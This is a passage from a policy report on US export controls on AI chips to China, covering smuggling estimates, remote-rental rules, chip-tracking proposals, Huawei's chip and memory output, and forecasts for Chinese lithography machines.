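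The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this a year later. It dropped the threshold for the speed of links between chips and added one for computing speed relative to the chip's area. Exporters also had to notify the government before selling some chips just below the control thresholds, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP) but faster memory. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a trained model.

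| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB per second) | Control that applied to sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 2,000 | 2022 rule |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | 2022 rule |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | 2023 rule |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | Licence requirement of April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | 2023 rule |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | 2023 rule |

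Like the MTOPS limits of the 1990s, the 2022 and 2023 rules did not cover memory speed, and designers could aim for chips that fell just under the published limits.

### From a worldwide rule to case-by-case licences

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to extend US controls on AI chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, let close allies buy freely and capped sales to most other countries at about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, unless the buyer had special authorisation. It also put export controls on the privately held weights of the most advanced closed models. Chipmakers and several allied governments objected. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

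Policy on the H20 reversed even faster. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required licences to export the chip to China, which halted sales, and in July it let sales resume. By April China had bought H20s worth almost $18 billion, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s. After July the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying more.

In January 2026 the United States began considering sales of a much faster chip, Nvidia's H200, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 is under both limits, while the B200 exceeds both. The seller must certify that the sales will not delay American orders and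 that China will receive no more than half as many units of the product as American customers have received. This generous cap would let Nvidia send China 500,000 H200s if it had shipped a million in the United States.

Few such sales seem to have followed. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) reports that Beijing has put up its own barriers to the chips, to promote domestic suppliers, and that Nvidia forecasts no data-centre revenue from China. So China has received fewer chips since mid-2025 than American policy alone would have allowed.

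### Who holds the world's AI chips

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States. About 10 percent has gone to China, including chips that China makes itself. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, although some of it is in data centres abroad.

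Individual sites show the same gap. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, has built a large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, using its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the world's largest.

### Estimating the smuggled share

Nobody records smuggled chips, so any total must come from indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so smuggling could be anything from a secondary source of China's compute to a larger one than legal imports and domestic factories combined.

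The estimate combines two calculations of the same quantity. The export-side calculation starts with cases of diverted or missing chips in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowers this total for allegations that may be false or overstated and for chips that may never have reached China, then raises it for undiscovered cases. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of diversion has come to light, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

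The other calculation starts from the Chinese grey market, where dealers sell restricted chips fairly openly because this is not illegal there. The researchers multiplied the number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, and arrived at a median of 700,000 chips.

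The two medians are close, which is reassuring, but the calculations are less independent than they look. Five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and much of both comes from journalists' reporting. The final estimate also averages random draws from the two distributions, which narrows its interval. If both sets of evidence have the same gaps, the true range is wider than the published one.

Two earlier estimates are lower. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024, and an analyst at ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025.

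| Period | Earlier estimate, H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Epoch AI's estimate (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates differ more in the type of chip they assume than in the number. Epoch AI assumes that more of the 2025 chips were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than two H100s. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for counting dealers, so the agreement among the three is weak evidence that they are right.

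Trade statistics provide separate evidence on how many restricted chips have reached China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) use similar mismatches to argue that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, a figure that also covers most of 2026. That would be about a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including their share of server and cooling power. They acknowledge that such mismatches are normal, partly because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, and that the category includes ordinary servers. Prices are better evidence, since servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than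 an ordinary server.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to say he was certain that nobody was diverting the company's chips to China, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the chips. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

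### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the compute on Epoch AI's list, so the total depends heavily on how they turn out. In the larger one, American prosecutors have charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers through a front company. The indictment alleges that most of the servers ended up in China, but it specifies only $510 million worth, which arrived in April and May 2025. Epoch AI's estimate ranges from half of the $2.5 billion to all of it.

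The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that ran data centres in Malaysia and rented computing power to Chinese customers. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion or more. When Nvidia took an inventory of Megaspeed's sites, it found servers containing the equivalent of about 86,000 processors. The remaining 50,000 or so may be in China, in storage or at a site that nobody counted, and Epoch AI's estimate of how many reached China starts at zero. Bloomberg has since reported finding Blackwell chips in a Chinese data centre with ties to the company.

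American officials were slow to act on what they knew about Megaspeed. The Commerce Department opened an investigation of the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A month later Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected it with Singapore's police. The department blacklisted it only in late November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce moved too late, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with China.

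Washington had the legal power to cut Megaspeed off in 2024 or 2025 but did not use it while negotiating with Beijing over trade. That hesitation matters for judging how well a chokepoint can work. CoCom's members faced a similar temptation not to enforce controls when they overlooked one another's sales.

### Renting chips abroad

For most of the period, Chinese developers could use restricted chips without smuggling them. A foreign cloud company could buy the chips legally and rent them to a Chinese customer after checking that customer against sanctions lists. Export law applies to goods that move from one place or owner to another, and a customer who rents time on a server in Malaysia receives no goods. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes such rentals. Representative Michael Lawler, who sponsored a bill on the subject that has passed the House, called rental a tool for sidestepping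 the controls.

Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell controlled chips to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries abroad. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into its own worldwide licensing system, and when the administration stopped enforcing that system, exporters became unsure whether the older requirement still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that it did in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May. According to Quartz (2026), it remained unclear whether Chinese AI companies had bought Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia during the year of uncertainty.

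In November 2026 the administration restricted the remote rental of advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) said the aim was to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that linked data centres count as one, and that the requirement also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers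 after buying the chips.

Twelve million units of TPP equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, a typical rate for large training runs, they would take about a year to perform the 10^25 operations at which the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risk. The exempt amount is therefore too small to train a competitive frontier model, but enough for much research and for running finished models. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks.

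The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers there are exempt if the government receives monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). In response, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

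Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

Closing the rental route removes some oversight, since the operators who rent out chips keep records and depend on American suppliers for spare parts and new chips. The rule may still be worthwhile as a way to deny China access to advanced chips because, according to The Straits Times, Chinese chipmakers remain well behind Nvidia.

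### Did the controls hold China back?

Huang, the best-known critic of the controls, called them a failure in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese competitors the motivation and state support to develop faster. Huang has an interest in opposing the controls because Nvidia loses sales to them, but his claim that they spurred a domestic industry is plausible. It fits the finding by Clayton and colleagues that Chinese companies responded to semiconductor controls by doing more research.

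China's greater effort to make its own AI chips has not yet produced output comparable to Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, largely because of other controls on chipmaking machines and memory. China had been subsidising chipmaking since well before 2022, so some of the effort would have happened anyway. But the controls clearly changed demand. Chinese AI companies that would have preferred Nvidia now have to buy Chinese chips, and Beijing reinforced this by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20.

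Chinese AI developers have mostly described the shortage as real. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told a Chinese newspaper in June 2025 that Huawei's best chip was a generation behind American ones, though he thought linking many chips together could make up for the gap. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less, citing the American companies' much larger supply of compute. These remarks are consistent with the customs data, though developers who want more chips or subsidies have reason to complain.

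A rough calculation suggests that the controls had set back the growth of China's AI chip stock by about 7 to 15 months by the end of 2025. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had brought in 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that at the end of 2025 the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents and China had about 1.9 million, including smuggled chips. At its old share, China would have had 4.4 to 5.5 million. The estimate of the delay assumes that China's stock would otherwise have doubled every six to ten months.

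This estimate probably overstates the effect of American policy by the end of 2025. China's share would have shrunk anyway as American companies multiplied their spending, and Beijing itself refused some of the chips. The estimate also leaves out the chips Chinese companies rented abroad. But the delay gets longer for as long as China's stock of chips grows more slowly than the rest of the world's.

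Smuggling and rental have weakened these controls more than Chinese factories have so far. The controls removed nearly all legal Nvidia supply, but circumvention provided about a third of a million to half a million H100-equivalents in 2025 alone, while supply from producers outside the controls barely grew. This leaves the US government in a better position than in the 1990s, when ordinary desktop chips overtook the export limits within a few years. Much of the leakage is due to gaps in enforcement, which governments can improve.

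### What the law already lets regulators see

Several newer rules let regulators collect information as well as block sales. An exporter applying to send H200s to China must list remote users from seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and show that the buyer will screen its own customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips match the application. These conditions offer access to chips in exchange for oversight, but regulators have learned little from them because few sales have gone through.

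The November 2026 rule goes further by requiring chipmakers, foundries and data centres to investigate their customers, including indirect owners, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A data centre that wants to keep serving Chinese companies above the limit has to identify them. This duty applies to particular customers and places, and no American law requires cloud companies in general to verify who their foreign customers are or to report large training runs. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024, but the Biden administration left office without finishing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* had included a milder version, a formal warning that a cloud company helping a foreign customer to train a very advanced model might be aiding an illegal export. The November rule permanently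 removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

Customer records would be useful because even a simple bill is enough to calculate the maximum computation a customer could have used for training on the rented chips, which is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed and the rental time. Ten thousand H100s, each performing about 10^15 operations per second, can do at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. That is enough to train a model above the European threshold but not one above California's. The bill alone is not enough to determine whether the customer trained a model, ran one, or did other work such as simulating the weather. It also omits any chips the customer rents elsewhere.

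### Tracking chips

Sastry and colleagues proposed an international registry that would record the owner of each advanced AI chip from the factory onwards. No country has created one. Nvidia knows who bought its chips but cannot reliably track where they went, as the Megaspeed inventory showed. A registry would have listed 136,000 processors under Megaspeed's name, and an inspector could have asked to see them.

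With a complete registry, inspectors would not have to visit every chip. Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips, each with a tamper-proof log of its work, and a developer uses 1,000 of them for an illegal training run. Since that is 1 percent of the chips, the chance that 500 random inspections would find none of them is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. But inspectors cannot sample unregistered chips, and China has hundreds of thousands of those. This is a large obstacle to any agreement with China that relies on accounting for nearly all chips.

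Location verification would check whether a registered chip has moved. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored in its hardware. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in mainland China. The method can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because a slow answer might result from a congested network. A chip without an internet connection cannot answer, so regulators would have to treat a prolonged lack of response as a reason to inspect.

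The technology for tracking chips is further along than the law. Recent Nvidia chips can prove their identity with such a key, and in December 2025 the company said it had built software that can estimate a chip's location from communication delays. Customers can choose whether to install the software, and smugglers have no reason to. A bill proposed in the Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips. Compulsory tracking would have flagged Megaspeed's missing processors within days, and it would also help with ordinary safety oversight by showing where large groups of chips are.

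### Chips that report or limit their own use

A chip's location doesn't show what the chip is doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory. Inspectors could later read the fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask the developer for a training record that matches them. If the developer had hidden a large training run, some fingerprints would match no record it could show. Regulators would have a check similar to nuclear inspectors' uranium measurements, but it would confirm how a model was trained and not whether it is dangerous.

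Other proposals would have the hardware enforce a rule directly. A chip could be built so that it cannot connect to more than a set number of others, which would allow small jobs and prevent large training runs, or so that it stops working unless it receives a new licence code every few weeks. Chipmakers already have some of the parts, such as secure areas on the chip and signed firmware, but nobody sells an AI chip with a complete system of this kind, and no law requires one. Owners would physically hold the chips for years, and a state would have the time and equipment to attack the secure parts. Ansari's doubts about technical feasibility apply most to these proposals.

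| Tool | Status in December 2026 | What it could show a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications and export reports | Law, mainly for China and five other countries | Who bought which chips |
| Customer checks by data centres | Law for those serving Chinese companies above the limit | Who rents chips and how many |
| Chip registry | Proposal | Who owns each chip |
| Location verification | Optional software; a Senate bill on tracking | Whether a chip is near a known server |
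| Logs of chip activity | Research proposal | Whether a declared training run matches the record |
| Built-in limits on use | Research proposal; some components exist | Little, since they block use instead of reporting it |

Customers outside the United States may refuse chips that can be tracked or shut down remotely. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had either capability. Nvidia denied that its chips did and argued publicly against adding a remote off switch. In the 1990s, foreign buyers avoided American encryption to which Washington held a spare key, but they had free alternatives. Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives, so Nvidia could probably get customers in most countries to accept location checks for as long as Huawei has few chips to export.

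Regulators could oversee the largest holders of AI compute without new hardware, because five American companies own most of it and already know who uses it. The 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report very large computing clusters. The November 2026 rule requires operators in Malaysia to find out which Chinese companies are using their servers, but no federal rule requires a US cloud company to tell the government when an American developer starts a training run of any size.

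## Chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory

Limits on finished chips would matter little if China could make enough good ones itself. The United States and its allies therefore also restrict the machines that Chinese factories use to make chips and the high-bandwidth memory that leading AI processors need. Huawei's output depends on both, and memory currently limits it most.

### From lithography machine to AI processor

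A chip begins as a disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine uses light to copy a circuit pattern from a mask onto the wafer. Other machines etch the pattern and deposit thin films of material, and the factory repeats these steps many times before cutting the wafer into separate pieces called dies. Chipmakers label each generation of their process in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means more transistors fit on a die.

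Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, and print 28 nm-class features in one exposure. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes, print finer patterns because their light has a much shorter wavelength. ASML also had 98.7 percent of the immersion DUV market in 2024, and Nikon of Japan had the rest. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, reports that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers and that each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components.

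An AI processor combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that supply the data. They sit side by side on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, which moves data much faster than the connections to ordinary memory on a circuit board. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies to eight HBM stacks.

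| Stage | Main suppliers | China's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML only | A prototype that has made no working chips |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, with a small share for Nikon | About five domestic machines planned for the year |
| Advanced logic dies | TSMC | SMIC makes 5–7 nm-class chips on ASML machines |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT is starting production, with low yields |
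| Packaging | TSMC for Nvidia's chips | Large, experienced packaging companies |

The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 at Washington's urging, and later restricted the better immersion DUV models. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and its factories can still buy some immersion models. The United States added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls in December 2024.

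### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. By its estimates, Huawei's chips will have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's that of 23 million. Huawei's total is under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of the confidence intervals. Nvidia will make 3.9 times as many chips, and its average chip will be 6.6 times as powerful. If Huawei matched Nvidia's volume without improving its chips, it would still produce only about 15 percent as much compute.

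The researchers reached the 1.5 million figure by working out how much memory Huawei could get from each source. The last column below follows from their totals, since a chip in Huawei's new Ascend 950 series does about half as much arithmetic as an H100.

| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
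| 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled before the controls, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Huawei split the 950 into two versions because HBM is scarce. The 950PR is for reading a user's prompt, when a model does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it moves, so slower memory has little effect on speed. The 950DT has faster memory and is for writing the answer, when the model has to read its weights from memory repeatedly.

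More than 40 percent of Huawei's compute in 2026 depends on foreign memory. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM just before the controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Huawei also relied on foreign logic dies. According to Epoch AI, it got around the controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo.

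The smuggling figure is the weakest part of the model. The researchers treated any monthly revenue above the usual level at two distributors of Samsung memory as sales of smuggled HBM, then converted it into gigabytes at an assumed $15 per gigabyte. They call the result highly speculative. The overall total has better support because it matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's shipping plans.

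Later reporting casts some doubt on the figure for Chinese HBM. CXMT, the country's largest maker of this type of memory, was still preparing in late October 2026 to start producing HBM3E, the kind in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's chips worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM but had not named the source. If Chinese factories supplied none of Huawei's HBM and Huawei found no replacement, its total would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3 percent of Nvidia's, which barely changes the conclusion.

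H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic. They overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, which spend more time idle because Huawei's software is less mature. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. But H100-equivalents understate the value of Huawei's chips for running finished models, where memory speed often matters most. The 950DT moves data to and from memory at half the speed of Nvidia's B300, probably for about half the price, so the two may cost about the same for that work.

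Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its next system will connect up to 8,192 chips, whereas Nvidia's fastest network connects 72. But any two of Nvidia's 72 chips can communicate at full speed, while data crossing Huawei's larger system passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published the figures needed to tell how much this slows the system.

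### Why memory is the limit now and chip performance later

Epoch AI's researchers also ask how much Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, excluding the stockpile, smuggling and the slower memory in the 950PR. They split Nvidia's lead into two factors, its supply of usable HBM and the amount of compute it pairs with each gigabyte.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
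|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia in 2026, it would be only 2.7 times behind, so nearly all of the gap comes from memory. In 2028, Huawei would still be nine times behind with equal memory, because Nvidia's chips will have improved much faster. Chip performance will therefore account for more of the gap by then, although the memory shortage will still be the slightly larger factor.

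The memory gap narrows because CXMT is expanding from a low base. Epoch AI uses estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will start 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

The growing gap in compute per gigabyte depends on the model's assumption that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chip will have 256 gigabytes of memory. Early reports put the figure at about 1,000. If Nvidia went back to the larger figure, it would pair much less compute with each gigabyte, and memory would stay the main limit for longer.

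With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. That figure leaves out the 950PR, so it understates what China can make without foreign memory. Adding 380,000 H100-equivalents of 950PR chips to the 120,000 made with Chinese HBM gives about 2 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026.

More smuggling would help Huawei, but not enough for it to catch up with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. This assumes that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could make enough logic dies to go with the memory, so 11 percent is better read as a ceiling. Growth in China's own HBM production would not close the gap by 2030 either. Epoch AI estimates that even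 if that production rose 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei's 2030 output would be 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia will make in 2028.

These comparisons cover only what Huawei makes, and China's supply of compute also includes smuggled and rented Nvidia chips.

### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

SMIC makes 7 nm chips without EUV machines by using multipatterning, which splits a pattern too fine for one exposure into several coarser ones and prints them in turn on the same layer. TSMC also used immersion DUV when it began 7 nm production in 2018. Multipatterning raises costs because each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep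 that twofold lead through 2030.

Factories also lose many chips to defects, and large dies suffer most. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, the formula gives a yield of 35 percent for a 400-square-millimetre die, 18 percent for one of 665 and 12 percent for one of 800. This is probably why Huawei cut the logic dies in its AI chips from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. (Chipmakers can rescue some flawed dies by switching off the faulty part, so real losses are smaller.)

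Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies on top of one another, which it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of 5 nm-class logic could hold as many transistors per square millimetre of chip as one layer made on a much finer process. Stacking is also easier for China to pursue, because it has strong packaging companies and US controls do not cover most of the bonding machines. Huawei began with phone chips in 2026, but it does not plan to stack the logic in its AI chips until 2030. At the yields above, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but fewer than 2 percent of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would, even before counting bonding failures. Nvidia is likely to ship stacked logic in 2028, on a finer process.

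### China's own lithography machines

SMIC makes its advanced chips on ASML machines. To expand that production without ASML, China has to build its own lithography machines, and in July 2026 it began making immersion DUV ones. The manufacturer is Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that absorbed engineers from China's two main lithography developers, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The company plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first will go to SMIC, CXMT and another chipmaker, Hua Hong.

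ASML ships about 130 immersion machines a year, so five is less than 4 percent of its output. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that the first Chinese machines are for testing on production lines and that nobody has published their speed or accuracy. ASML's best immersion machine processes 330 wafers an hour. Many important parts of the Chinese machines come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited output this year. Japan could therefore restrict China's supply of these machines as well as the imported ones they are meant to replace.

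The existing ASML machines also need maintenance. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to five Chinese companies and forbid anyone to service the ones they have. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt similar restrictions. Since all of China's advanced chips come from these machines, a servicing ban would do damage sooner than a ban on new sales. Chinese factories have prepared by hiring independent engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market. Foreign governments would also lose some information under a servicing ban, because a company that services machines probably knows where they are and how heavily customers use them.

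China is further behind in EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. According to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), the machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and can generate EUV light but has not produced a working chip. The team that built it included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines.

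In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a different EUV light source, which produced just over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports the company's claims that 90 percent of the source's components were Chinese and that it would be ready for commercial use in three to five years. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, so a 15-watt source would take about 40 times as long to provide the light needed to expose a wafer. An EUV machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and an equally precise stage to move the wafer.

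Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, suggested that Beijing might publicise prototypes to persuade Washington that controls are pointless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Ahn added that China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier, with no word since of anyone using it in mass production.

### Forecasts of self-sufficiency

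The July news does little to undermine the AI Futures Project's forecast from a month earlier, although *Mid-2030s at the earliest* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, presented it as an embarrassment for the project. The project had forecast that chip factories would use Chinese immersion DUV machines for 7 nm production on a large commercial scale in the mid-2030s. Five machines for testing are a long way from that, and the project had already taken into account reports that a Chinese prototype was on trial at SMIC.

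The AI Futures Project used ASML's history to estimate, in two ways, when China would reach 7 nm production with its own DUV machines. The first compares whole industries. The world's chipmakers took 27 to 30 years to get from early DUV machines to 7 nm production in 2018. Adding 30 years to 2002, when China founded its first lithography company, gives 2032, and adding 27 to 2011, when that company sold its first DUV machine, gives 2038. The second compares products. China's 2025 prototype resembled ASML's machines from about 2007, and ASML took another 8 to 11 years to reach 7 nm, which suggests 2033 to 2036. The same methods give 2037 to 2044 for EUV.

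| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale 7 nm chip production in 2032–2038 | Large-scale 5 nm chip production in 2037–2044 |
| UBS, a Swiss bank, September 2026 | High-volume production of machines in 2028–2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
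| Sources in China's EUV project, December 2025 | None | First working chips by 2030, against an official target of 2028 |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. ASML had what could be called pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006, 13 years before its customers used one for commercial production. So Patel's forecast for 2030 is compatible with the AI Futures Project's for the late 2030s. The DUV forecasts differ more. If UBS is right and Chinese factories adopt the new machines quickly, the AI Futures Project's range is probably a few years too late.

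Its method has some bias in that direction. ASML's 11 years from 2007 to 2018 include time when no chipmaker was ready to make 7 nm chips, whereas Chinese chipmakers want them now. Chinese engineers also know which approaches worked. ASML tried xenon in its EUV light source before settling on drops of tin, and they can skip that step. China can also steal designs, take apart machines it already owns and, as the AI Futures Project notes, use increasingly capable AI for simulation and software.

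Other differences make China slower. ASML bought its optics from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf, both leaders in their fields before EUV existed, and its customers TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in it to keep the work going. China has to improve its suppliers, machine builders and chip factories at the same time. One company's history is also a weak basis for a forecast. Still, centrifuges are a misleading comparison, because small teams of engineers developed them in about two years, and no small team could build a machine with 100,000 parts. For Chinese EUV, the mid-to-late 2030s seem a reasonable central guess.

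### Time gained, or a competitor created?

China identified these weaknesses before the controls on machines and memory began. In 2018 the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* published a series on 35 "chokepoint" technologies for which the country relied on foreign suppliers. The list included lithography machines, chips, photoresist (the light-sensitive coating on a wafer) and industrial software, including chip design programs. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, later translated it.

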